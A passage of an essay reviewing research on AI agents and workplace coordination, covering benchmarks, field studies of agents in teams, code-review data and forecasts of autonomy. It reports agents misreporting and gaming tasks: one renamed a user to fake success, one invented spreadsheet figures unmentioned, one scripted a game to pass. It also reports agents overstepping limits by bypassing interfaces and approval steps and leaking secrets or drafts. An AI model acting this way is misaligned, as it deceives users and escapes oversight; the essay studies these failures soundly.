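METR's November update also included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving. On evaluation design, newer ones such as Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

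In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI's own staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models that lead its index of AI capabilities.

The largest claimed gap comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compares METR-style horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Naam estimates that the best models in September 2026 should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. The central estimate is about 12 minutes from OpenAI's data and about nine minutes from Google's, which makes the METR-style figure 133 and 177 times larger, respectively.

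Naam inferred the 26.7 hours from Epoch's index; METR did not measure it. Naam acknowledges the objections that the index may be a poor guide and that some of the companies' real tasks may have been impossible. Part of the gap may also come from context. If the companies' task lengths reflect how long their own experienced staff would take, METR's ratio between contractors and maintainers would account for a factor of 5 to 18 of the 133-fold gap, leaving roughly a 7- to 27-fold difference.

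Coordination may explain some of what remains, but so could vague goals, stricter reviewers or harder technical problems. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give agents the same task with and without the coordination around it.

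## Do agents do worse when coordination is put back into the test?

Two research groups have run experiments close to that one, one with a simulated customer and the other with pairs of coding agents. In both, agents succeeded much less often when they had to work with someone else. Other tests with colleagues don't isolate coordination this way, but they show more about how agents fail at it.

### The same task with and without someone else

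*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) simulates technical support at a telephone company. A customer might have no mobile data because the phone is in airplane mode and the account doesn't allow roaming. The agent can look up the account and enable roaming, but only the customer can see the phone's screen or change its settings. A language model, GPT-4.1, plays the customer and has 30 tools for operating a simulated phone. The agent has to ask the customer to check the status bar or switch off airplane mode, then use the reply to decide what to try next.

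For comparison, the researchers gave the agent all the controls, including the customer's, and a ticket summarizing the problem. Putting the customer back reduced each model's successes by more than a third. GPT-4.1's success rate fell by 18 percentage points to 34%, and that of o4-mini, another OpenAI model, fell by 25 points to 42%, so they must have solved about 52% and 67% of the tasks alone.

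In a third version, the agent received the full list of steps and only had to get the customer to carry them out. Both models did better than in the ordinary version, so they had also been struggling with the diagnosis. When a problem took more than seven steps to fix, the models almost always failed with a customer and often failed alone.

Mistakes by the simulated customer caused some of the drop. People checked 50 of the telephone conversations and found three in which the customer made a mistake that prevented a solution. At that rate, customer mistakes would explain at most about six of the lost points.

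*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested coordination between equals. Each of its 652 tasks pairs two new features for an open-source program. In one condition, a single agent adds both features. In the other, two agents add one each, working at the same time on separate machines and exchanging messages. The features are compatible but tend to affect the same code. For example, one agent may change how the program saves images while the other adds a backup to the same process. Software then merges the two agents' changes and runs the tests for both features.

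Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent building both features. Exchanging messages reduced conflicting edits but didn't raise the success rate.

In one respect, CooperBench is harsher than most software teams' practice, because it gives agents no chance to fix a serious merge conflict. A small model resolves trivial conflicts, such as differences in formatting, but if the changes still won't merge, both agents fail. Human developers would normally see the conflict and fix it. CooperBench therefore measures how well agents avoid conflicts, but not how well they repair them. Two people who couldn't see each other's code might also struggle, and a comparison with a single agent can't show how much.

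### Asking, and acting on the answer

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) gives agents 175 tasks in a simulated software company with internal websites and a chat system. Claude 3.5 Sonnet plays the staff, each of whom has a name, a role and a list of responsibilities. In one task, the agent fills in part of an American tax form and has to ask the finance director about two ambiguous questions. Contacting the right person earns three of the task's eight points.

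The best agent, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks. Most models did poorly on tasks that required the chat system, and Xu and colleagues concluded that the models lacked communication skills. But they also did poorly on tasks that required online office software, where some agents got stuck because they couldn't close a welcome message. The chat tasks differed from the others in many ways, so their low scores don't show how much harder a task becomes when the agent has to consult a colleague.

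Two agents failed when they had to work with other people. One asked a colleague, Alex, whom it should introduce itself to next. Alex suggested Chen Xinyi, but the agent treated the task as finished and never contacted her. The other couldn't find the person it needed to question, so it renamed another user to that person's name, which made it look as though it had found the right person.

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) contains 108 computer tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent fills in purchase orders for an accountant, following limits that a manager has posted in the team chat. While the agent is reading the requests, the manager makes an exception for a camera. The manager later raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. The agent has to notice these messages and correct decisions it has already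 made. Claude Opus 4.7 filled in the form properly but missed a late approval. GPT-5.5 failed for a more technical reason. It edited the file directly and overwrote a protected row.

The best agent, using Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of all tasks. The researchers say tasks with changing conditions were among those agents handled worst, but their raw scores only partly support this. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each completed 30% of the 10 tasks with changing conditions, compared with 13% to 18% of all tasks. With partial credit, both models scored about 46% on these tasks and 49% overall, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, scored 22% on these tasks and about 42% overall. Ten tasks are too few for firm conclusions, and GPT-5.5 passed one of them, a browser game, by writing a script to play it.

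Six tasks test whether an agent asks the user when something is missing. In one, the agent completes a student visa application and should notice that the applicant's bank certificate shows $12,000 when the program costs $18,000. Weaker agents submitted the application anyway. Opus 4.7 asked for a new certificate and checked it before submitting. In one run, an agent asked the user again because the new certificate was in a hidden folder, had a random file name, and showed the same account number and dates as the old one. The way the test delivered the file probably caused these oddities, but a careful employee would have asked about them too.

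When agents met an obstacle, they often worked around it without asking. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of their runs, for instance by calling a website's hidden functions. In a real company, bypassing the interface may skip an approval step.

Agents also have to know what they shouldn't share. *CRMArena-Pro* (2025) tests this in simulated business work, with scenarios where the agent must recognize that it might disclose sensitive data. In the service-date case, an agent with permission to read the merger clause would still have to avoid quoting it to the employee. In OSWorld 2.0, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got full marks for a healthcare project even though it had uploaded a secret access key with the code. Only a separate safety check detected the key.

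### What people did differently on the same tasks

Without a human comparison, it's hard to know which of these failures are specific to agents. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared agents with hired freelancers on 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, with three freelancers per task. The researchers recorded both groups' actions and grouped them into steps.

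About 83% of the steps taken by the agents and the people matched, nearly always in the same order. But the agents wrote programs to do almost everything, even to make slides and logos, whereas people used a variety of visual tools. People also tended to reread the instructions partway through long tasks, and the more proficient ones often checked their intermediate results.

The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers'. On tasks that both completed, the agents took 88% less time. The researchers could estimate costs for only two of the agents, which came to $0.94 and $2.39 per task, while a freelancer charged $24.79 on average.

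Some of the agents' failures came at points where an employee could have asked for help. One agent couldn't read scanned bills, so it invented plausible figures and put them in the spreadsheet without mentioning it. Another had trouble extracting numbers from company reports the user had supplied, and looked for other copies on the web. That can work for public reports but not for a confidential merger agreement. Manus, one of the four agents, checked with the user more often than the others. How often an agent asks may therefore depend on how developers build it as well as on the underlying model.

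Handing one step to a person sometimes made a large difference. Manus failed a data analysis task because it got stuck looking for the files. When a person gathered the files first, it produced a correct spreadsheet and finished 68.7% faster than a person working alone. This was one demonstration, and the obstacle was finding files in a directory, not getting them from a colleague. But benchmark designers usually gather the files in advance, and here that step determined whether the agent succeeded.

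The freelancers could also use AI, and did in about a quarter of their runs. Those who used it for particular steps worked 24.3% faster than those who didn't use it, while those who gave it the whole task were 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and debug the results. The slowdown figure is weak evidence because it comes from only about three runs. The researchers also suspect that less skilled workers were more likely to hand over the whole task.

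### Can a simulated person stand in for a real one?

The simulated people in these tests usually answer at once, don't forget what is in their instructions, and have no work or interests of their own. In the service-date case, the former payroll clerk might be on holiday, misremember how the old company recorded leave, or worry about being blamed.

Two studies in 2026 replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, with real people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play airline and retail customers in 165 tasks, then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as customers. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time.

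The simulated customers made the job easier by volunteering more information. A real customer might ask for help with a return and give only a first name, while a simulated one would supply a full name, an email address and an order number. Real customers also wrote more short messages, were less polite, and complained more often when things went wrong. When the researchers told one simulated customer to behave more like the people in their study, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index.

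Even the scores from tests with real people are uncertain. The participants thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic scoring marked as failures, and had failed or only partly succeeded in a third of those it marked as successes.

For *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to try 18 retail tasks with a GPT-4o agent. They chose tasks on which the agent's success rate with simulated customers ranged from 0% to 100% and averaged 50%. With American participants, the average was close to that, at 45.2%, but the agent solved 30.8% of the tasks it had never solved with a simulated customer and only 39.0% of those it had solved 60% of the time.

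Chance probably explains part of the first difference. The researchers classed a task as hardest if the agent failed it in all five simulated runs, but the agent might have succeeded in a sixth. The average also combines groups with different success rates, 50.6% for speakers of standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. So the simulation was about right on average for the first group and more than 10 points too optimistic for the second.

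The failures also had different causes. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They attributed 62% of the failures with people to the customer alone, for reasons such as misunderstanding or only partly following the instructions, compared with 40% of the failures with simulated customers. Noticing when the other person has misunderstood is a large part of coordination, and an agent gets less practice at it with a simulated partner.

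Scores also depend on which model plays the customer. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only that model, GPT-4o's success rate on the full set of retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. This makes scores harder to compare when teams use different models as the simulated user. The original OSWorld 2.0 tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6 in that role, while *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) used one Qwen model as the agent, the simulated user and the judge of some of the results.

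Both studies with real people involved customers, so they give only indirect evidence about simulated colleagues. Xu and colleagues checked an early version of the 41 tasks in TheAgentCompany that involve colleagues and found a problem with the role-playing in only one. But in their own example, a simulated colleague named Alex says that Chen Xinyi is on the frontend team, while the company's staff list gives her job as human resources manager. Real colleagues make such mistakes too, but a benchmark designer would want to know about them, because an agent that contacted the wrong person might only have followed bad advice.

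### Is the penalty shrinking?

The drop in scores from adding a simulated customer has almost disappeared on τ²-bench's telephone tasks. Earlier models scored 18 and 25 points lower with the customer than without. In August 2025, two months after the benchmark came out, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 solved 96.7% of the tasks with the customer, so its drop could be at most 3.3 points.

Yet GPT-5 was also one of the models that lost about half their successes in CooperBench, so coordination evidently takes more than one skill. The telephone customer has no plan and mostly does what the agent asks, while two coding agents each have a plan that the other can't see. Most office work probably falls between these cases. The payroll clerk would only have to answer a question, but the lawyer and the benefits administrator would have their own priorities.

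CooperBench also shows why a single score gap can mislead. The gap between one agent and two was smaller for the weakest models, but only because they solved so few tasks alone. A model that solves 5% of the tasks alone can't lose more than five points by working with a partner. The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty and narrower on very easy or very hard ones. As models improve on a fixed set of tasks, the gap may therefore grow before it shrinks, even if they get steadily better at coordinating.

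The stronger models did nearly as well on OSWorld 2.0 when conditions changed as they did overall, which fits the more optimistic view. Developers have since released more capable models, so current agents probably do better on all of these tests.

Progress with simulated people may not carry over fully to real ones. GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5, but in Zhou and colleagues' study its success rate was still up to 14 points lower with people than with simulated customers. Developers who train agents against simulated partners could close the gap on the benchmarks but leave much of this difference in place.

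## Who does the coordination work when agents enter a real workplace?

Simulated colleagues have to deal with an agent only for the length of a test. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) at Google studied people who worked with one for up to five months. Their agent, called Team Agent, joined more than 20 teams at a large technology company.

Team Agent had its own account, so a team could add it to group chats, shared documents and bug trackers as it would a new colleague. It answered requests and also acted unprompted, for instance by filing a bug report after reading a discussion of the fault. Its developers built it mainly to do coordination work, such as summarizing long threads, scheduling meetings and tracking projects. It produced more than 11,000 responses in five months. The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 teams, including some who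 liked the agent and some who didn't.

### What the agent took over

Team Agent did take over some coordination. One participant posted a design document that got lost in the team chat. A month later, a technical lead asked the agent for a good design document, and it found that one, which the lead approved. In a channel with 1,500 members, it persuaded two people who were dominating the conversation to move to a side thread. It suggested a meeting when another exchange dragged on, and told one participant that their work had drifted from the team's plan. People also used it for summaries and routine administration, and one called it a "lifesaver".

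### The work it made for other people

Team Agent treated every file in a shared folder as equally current, so it quoted old or speculative notes as if they were settled. It also compared versions of documents and left comments marking the differences as errors. Developers on one team arrived to a mass of notifications about these comments, and many lost time that morning dealing with false corrections.

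On another team, the agent tagged a vice president in 16 engineering bugs, which an executive would not normally fix. When a colleague asked a participant how their poster was going, the participant replied that it was looking good and they couldn't wait to show it. The agent then posted a link to the unfinished poster, which it had found in the team's folder.

A simple scoring rule might have passed all of these actions. The bugs existed, the versions differed, and the link led to the right poster. The mistakes were about who should see something and when, and the team had never written down rules for that.

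Some of the agent's messages also made it harder for people to coordinate. When someone asked for help in a chat and the agent replied, colleagues assumed somebody was handling the problem and stayed silent. One participant called this a "bystander effect". Emoji reactions caused similar confusion, because people used them to show they had seen or dealt with something. In the London Underground control room, staff could rely on such small signals because they came from colleagues who were paying attention.

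The agent sometimes mistook a lively debate for a conflict and offered to schedule a meeting between the two people involved. They then had to turn down a meeting neither of them had wanted.

People took on new work to manage the agent. One participant said they had to watch everything it did. Another team treated it like a new hire and gave it low-stakes tasks in its own chat, where mistakes were easy to correct. Some people moved sensitive conversations, such as those about hiring, to channels the agent couldn't read. Up to nine people gave the agent instructions, and it was unclear whose it should follow.

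To prevent one kind of leak, the developers kept private conversations with the agent out of its group discussions. But a good program manager often learns something in private and uses it to guide a group without repeating it. The agent could no longer do this, so people had to carry the information between conversations.

These interviews show what can go wrong, but not how often it does or whether the agent saved more time than it took up. The researchers relied on people's accounts and did not measure changes in their work. All 17 participants worked for one company that was keen on AI, and eight had used the agent for a month or less. The agent's developers are among the authors, although they did not conduct the interviews or see the raw data. They had deliberately given the agent a lot of initiative to see how teams would react. An agent with less initiative would probably have caused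 less trouble, but might also have been less useful.

### People who make AI systems work

Researchers had seen people do this kind of work for simpler AI systems. *Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020) describes how Duke University's hospital introduced Sepsis Watch, which estimates emergency patients' risk of sepsis, a deadly complication of infection. The software produced a risk score, but someone had to get a doctor to act on it. Rapid response nurses did most of this work. They needed tact to bring the scores to people above them in the hierarchy. According to Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, they also drew on their knowledge of the team's schedules.

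For *Patchwork*, Fox and colleagues (2023) observed and interviewed workers at two sites in the American waste industry that had introduced AI and automation during the pandemic. They found that frontline workers put substantial effort into making the technology fit the work. In *Stories from the Frontline*, Kang and Fox (2022) report that waste workers worried about the safety of the devices in congested areas and wanted better training at every level of the organization.

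This work may not disappear as the systems improve. In *Patchwork Nation* (2025), Roosevelt Forward objects that technology designers often describe such patching as temporary, although the problems persist. Some evidence of this persistence comes from a South Korean ride-pooling service, where software matches passengers and plans routes for human drivers. For *Frontstage Mediation Work* (2026), Sohn, Kwak and colleagues interviewed 16 drivers 18 to 22 months after the service began in their regions, when the drivers had settled into their routines.

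The drivers' extra work often began when the software was working as intended. For example, a detour to collect another passenger may be efficient overall but annoy someone already in the car. One driver watched passengers in the mirror as soon as a detour appeared on the screen. Drivers apologized for delays they hadn't caused and made up plausible explanations for routes they hadn't chosen. Some took shortcuts or let people out near the official stop, and one admitted to speeding to make up time. The system's logs might record a departure from the route, but not the reason for it.

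A more accurate system would not necessarily remove this work, because the passengers want different things. Better explanations on the passengers' phones might remove some of it. The drivers also had a particular reason to keep passengers happy, since passenger ratings affected their evaluations.

Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management, including five in banking. When software refused loans, the bankers had to explain the refusals to customers, although they had no authority over the decision. An HR employee whose company used an agent to set service dates could end up in the same position. The agent might work out the date in seconds, but the employee would still have to defend it to someone who had expected a better pension.

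Office workers who use AI for their own writing also take on new tasks. In *The Fabricated Front*, Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra (2026) analyzed 1,250 short interviews about AI at work that Anthropic had conducted with an AI interviewer. They argue that much of the effort AI saves in writing a document returns as prompting, checking and repair that nobody else sees. They counted how often people described concealing or protecting different aspects of their work, but did not measure the hours people spent on prompting, checking and repair.

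The fieldwork is good evidence that coordination moves to other people when AI enters a workplace, but weaker evidence that the total stays the same. None of these researchers compared the hours people spent on coordination before and after AI arrived. The nurses' extra work may also have been small compared with the benefit of treating sepsis earlier.

### Twice as many pull requests

Software companies keep better records of one kind of coordination, developers' reviews of each other's pull requests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses these records to study 802 developers at a business software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

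The company reached that goal in ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and by the end AI had written about 90% of them. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

Developers chose when to start using AI, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the doubling came from changes across the company that they could not clearly attribute to AI. They also consider the company an unusually favorable case because it did not limit spending on AI tools.

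Reviewing was harder to speed up. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The company expanded automated review from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%.

People still did more reviewing in total. If the share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68% while the total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times what it was, the number reviewed by a human grew to about 2.4 times what it was. Most of the additional reviews were approvals without comment, which may take very little time. AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merge, after adjusting for size and author.

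The company therefore moved some of the work to reviewers and some to software, and may have stopped doing some of it. This doesn't seem to have caused an immediate drop in quality, because the share of changes that developers reverted (undid) didn't rise. That is encouraging for automated review, but He and colleagues warn that reverts miss many defects and any long-term difficulty in maintaining the code. Colleagues also learn about each other's code through review, and the harm from losing that might appear only when someone has to fix a program that nobody else has read.

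Human review has declined outside this company too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organizations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no signs of AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests that did. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors equally, so a few prolific people may account for much of it. Among "fleet operators", a group with especially heavy automation, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. These contributors already got less review than others before coding agents were in use.

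### Why did releases rise so much less than code?

After a pull request is merged, more work remains before people can use the product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more of this process for over 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier.

The estimated combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone was a 180% increase in commits (saved sets of code changes). The estimated increase was 50% for the number of projects a developer contributed to and 30% for releases (published versions of a program).

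The comparison between 180% and 30% exaggerates the gap somewhat. Demirer and colleagues could not measure how agents that work alone affect releases, so the 30% covers only the other two kinds of tools, which raised commits by about 140%.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a "weak-link" model. Each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and one can't easily replace the other. They fitted the model to the effects of autocomplete, which helps only with writing code. If the output of one stage grows by a factor G and people put in the same effort as before, the fitted model predicts that the next stage grows by:

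(0.75 × G⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

If G is infinite, the first term vanishes and the next stage grows by a factor of only 1.59. Lines of code become releases in five steps, passing through files, commits, pull requests and projects. Applying the formula at each step gives a gain in releases of about 9%, even with unlimited code. Agents did better than this, probably because they also help at later stages, such as by preparing pull requests.

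The model fits the data reasonably well, but it assumes that human effort limits output, so the fit can't show that it does. Human effort also includes much more than coordination. Someone testing a program alone or deciding what it should do is doing focal work, and an agent that did these things badly would slow releases even if the developer had no colleagues.

The measures could account for part of the gap. A developer who works twice as fast on the same project still contributes to one project. A team that releases monthly can put twice as many improvements into each version without releasing more often. AI tools also tend to write longer code, which raises the number of lines much more than the number of commits. The average number of lines per commit did not fall, which suggests that developers were not dividing their work into smaller commits.

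Some of the missing releases may also have come too late to be counted. The effect on releases built up gradually, and Demirer and colleagues followed developers for only 30 weeks after they adopted a tool.

AI may also have encouraged people to start projects that few others want. The number of new apps in Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. The share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The new apps may be worse, or people may have no more time than before to discover and try them. Neither would be a failure of coordination inside a software team. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) also found faster growth in public software activity, but cautions that the data don't show how much of that activity produced usable software.

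Coordination is one plausible cause of the gap, and the review figures from He and colleagues make it more likely that coordination matters in companies. But neither study measures how much of the gap it explains. To measure that, researchers would need to know how long each change waited for a person, what that person did, and whether the change would have reached users sooner without the wait.

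### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

A simple calculation shows how much coordination could matter. It uses Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up. If focal work takes up a share f of the week, an agent makes it s times faster, and briefing and checking the agent add a share k, then output is multiplied by:

1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s + k)

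Suppose someone works 40 hours a week, half on focal work and half on coordination. The table shows how long the same week's output would take with an agent.

| Situation | Coordination | Focal work | Briefing and checking | Total | Output per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 20 hours | 20 hours | 0 | 40 hours | 1.0 times |
| Focal work 10 times faster | 20 hours | 2 hours | 0 | 22 hours | 1.8 times |
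| The same, with briefing and checking | 20 hours | 2 hours | 4 hours | 26 hours | 1.5 times |
| Instant focal work, with briefing and checking | 20 hours | 0 | 4 hours | 24 hours | 1.7 times |
| Focal work 10 times faster and half as much coordination, with briefing and checking | 10 hours | 2 hours | 4 hours | 16 hours | 2.5 times |

Once focal work is ten times faster, making it instant raises output only from 1.5 to 1.7 times its original level, while halving coordination time raises it to 2.5 times. If briefing and checking took 18 hours, the tenfold speedup would not increase output.

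The person's job would also change. In the third case, someone who still worked 40 hours would spend about 31 of them on coordination, six on briefing and checking the agent, and three on focal work. Coordination hours would rise because the person would handle more pieces of work, each needing as much coordination as before.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that coordination takes up half the week. That figure is only an illustration, since the ethnographers didn't time coordination. If it took up a fifth, the same agent would raise output 2.6 times, even with four hours of briefing and checking.

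The other assumption is that coordination grows in proportion to output. This is reasonable for approvals, since each new purchase or pull request may need one, but a weekly team meeting doesn't get longer just because everyone writes faster. If all 20 hours of coordination were fixed, the other 20 hours would produce 3.3 times the old output, because each old week's output would take six hours. Without briefing and checking, they would produce ten times the old output. Most jobs probably have both kinds of coordination, so we can't tell from the 1.5-fold gain at He and colleagues' company how much coordination its developers do.

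People may also use the saved time in ways the calculation doesn't include. Axios' *AI boosts productivity for workers but could hurt them long-term, study finds* (2026) describes an eight-month study of a technology company with about 200 workers, where AI made employees more productive without reducing their workload.

The measured gain also depends on who does the checking. If a colleague spends the four hours, the person using the agent appears to produce 1.8 times as much. A study that followed only that person would record the larger gain and miss the colleague's lost time.

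## How does the omission skew forecasts of reliability and autonomy?

Forecasters use benchmark trends to predict when agents will be able to do a kind of work without supervision. If the benchmarks omit coordination, these forecasts can go wrong in three ways:

- **Level error:** agents are further behind on coordination-heavy work than on benchmark tasks, but improve equally fast at both.
- **Rate error:** agents improve more slowly at coordination-heavy work, so the gap keeps widening.
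- **Bottleneck error:** agents have the skill, but people have not given them the authority or trust to use it.

The evidence best supports a level error. It also includes clear examples of bottlenecks, but how long they last is uncertain. There is a plausible reason to expect a rate error, but little sign of one so far.

### One year late or nearly three

Suppose agents have a time horizon of 40 hours on benchmark tasks and five hours on coordination-heavy work. A forecaster wants to know when they will reach 167 hours, about a month of human work.

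| Type of work | Horizon now | Doubling time | Time until 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks | 40 hours | 4 months | 8 months |
| Coordination-heavy work, level error only | 5 hours | 4 months | 20 months |
| Coordination-heavy work, level and rate errors | 5 hours | 8 months | 40 months |

An eightfold gap is three doublings, so if the gap stays constant, agents reach every milestone a year later than forecast. If they instead improve half as fast on work that involves coordination, this forecast is 32 months too early, and forecasts of later milestones are off by more. After two years, the horizon on benchmark tasks would be 64 times the horizon on work that involves coordination, instead of eight times.

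The eightfold gap is an assumption. METR's messiness results are consistent with an error in the level of performance, not in its rate of improvement, since models did worse on messier tasks but improved at about the same rate. However, those tasks involved no colleagues.

### Tasks that researchers hand to agents

OpenAI's records of its own research are closer to real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finished tasks from the company's researchers without human intervention, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures.

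| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The October figures imply a 50% time horizon of two or three hours, compared with about a work week on METR's tasks. That gap is about four doublings, or 16 months at four months per doubling. However, much of it, like the gap Naam calculated, may reflect experienced staff's familiarity with their own work rather than coordination.

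The figures also give some indication of how fast agents are improving. In October, agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so their time horizon more than doubled in seven months. Fitting METR's kind of curve to the four percentages gives a doubling time of roughly two and a half to five months, which is about as fast as progress on benchmarks. This is evidence that forecasts based on benchmarks don't get the rate of progress on this kind of work badly wrong.

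OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate. Suppose agents always succeed at 70% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If the share of easy tasks rose from 22% to 60%, the overall success rate would rise from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. Researchers could also hand over harder tasks as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

Success also varied by type of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users. Noticing problems is an important part of coordination, so the 79% is encouraging, although a training run gives much clearer signals than a colleague who has misunderstood something. The code for serving models has to work with other systems, which may require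 more coordination, but it may also be technically harder to write.

All these figures cover only work that a researcher chose to delegate. By then, the researcher had decided what needed doing and had the authority to assign it. The success rates therefore don't measure how well an agent would decide what to do or get the authority to do it.

Forecasts could still get the rate of improvement wrong. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that several measures of AI capability had accelerated, apparently around the release of reasoning models in 2024. It warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and they can reward correct code more easily than a well-judged message to a manager. However, adding a simulated customer to τ²-bench's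 telephone tasks lowered earlier models' scores, and that drop almost disappeared with GPT-5. Agents can apparently improve quickly at a coordination skill once developers have a way to test it.

### When an agent has the skill but not the authority

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a case at Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken software pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. If the engineer doesn't reply until the next morning, a more capable model has to wait just as long to deploy it.

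An agent can work alone only when it has both the skill and the authority, so a forecast needs a date for each. If agents will have the skill to deploy code in eight months but a company won't let them do it alone for two years, they will deploy code alone in two years. If technical progress were twice as fast, they would have the skill in four months but still wouldn't deploy code alone for two years, unless the company gave permission sooner because the models were better.

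An agent can take a long time to earn trust if the work is infrequent. Suppose an HR department will let an agent set service dates without review once the department is 95% confident that fewer than 1% are wrong. It would need about 300 correct cases in a row, because an agent with a 1% error rate has about a 5% chance of getting that many right (0.99^299 ≈ 0.05). At ten cases a month, this would take two and a half years. One error would prolong the trial, and the department might start again whenever it changed models. Testing the agent on old cases would be much faster, but the files may contain the final dates without the phone calls that settled them.

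In practice, people often extend trust much faster than this. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, analyzed use of OpenAI's Codex, an agent for coding and other work. In about the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who had given it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. More than 10% of users managed three or more agents at once at some point each week.

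This is good evidence that people are willing to delegate longer tasks, but it doesn't show that they let agents act on the results without review. Individuals can also decide for themselves, whereas the HR department may need approval from lawyers and payroll. Johnston and colleagues found that adoption was lower and more uneven outside OpenAI than inside it. The researchers were OpenAI employees or paid contractors, so they have an interest in showing rapid adoption, though the main counts come from usage records.

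The Anthropic engineer's approval is a bottleneck, but a company could remove it by changing its policy. Other bottlenecks may depend on law or on customers' willingness to accept a machine's decision. Knowing how long a task an agent can do doesn't help much in predicting when any of these bottlenecks will change.

### Thirty steps at 98% each

A forecast of autonomy also depends on what happens to errors during a long job. Suppose a job has 30 steps, an agent gets each one right 98% of the time, and a single uncorrected error spoils the result. The job succeeds 55% of the time:

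0.98^30 ≈ 0.55

If someone notices and repairs four errors in five, only 0.4% of steps leave an error behind, and the job succeeds 89% of the time:

0.996^30 ≈ 0.89

By comparison, halving the original error rate to 1% without repairing any errors would raise the success rate only to 74%. The table shows how the success rate changes with the share of errors repaired, and how it changes if five of the steps involve other people and go right only 90% of the time.

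| Share of errors repaired | All 30 steps at 98% | 25 steps at 98%, five at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 36% |
| One in five | 62% | 44% |
| Four in five | 89% | 82% |
| 19 in 20 | 97% | 95% |

These calculations assume that errors are independent, so a mistake at one step doesn't make another mistake more likely. They also assume that every error has the same chance of repair and that repairs cause no new errors.

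Errors in real work often come in clusters. If the HR employee's agent misreads the merger clause, it may get the service date wrong for everyone in the group. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI withdrew three mathematics manuscripts the day after releasing them because a sign error had undermined one argument and work that depended on it.

When errors cluster, more jobs can succeed than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, all the errors would fall in the same 2% of jobs and the other 98% would succeed. But clustering also makes errors harder to repair. An agent that misread the clause may misread it again when it checks its work, whereas the consultant who helped draft the clause would probably notice the mistake.

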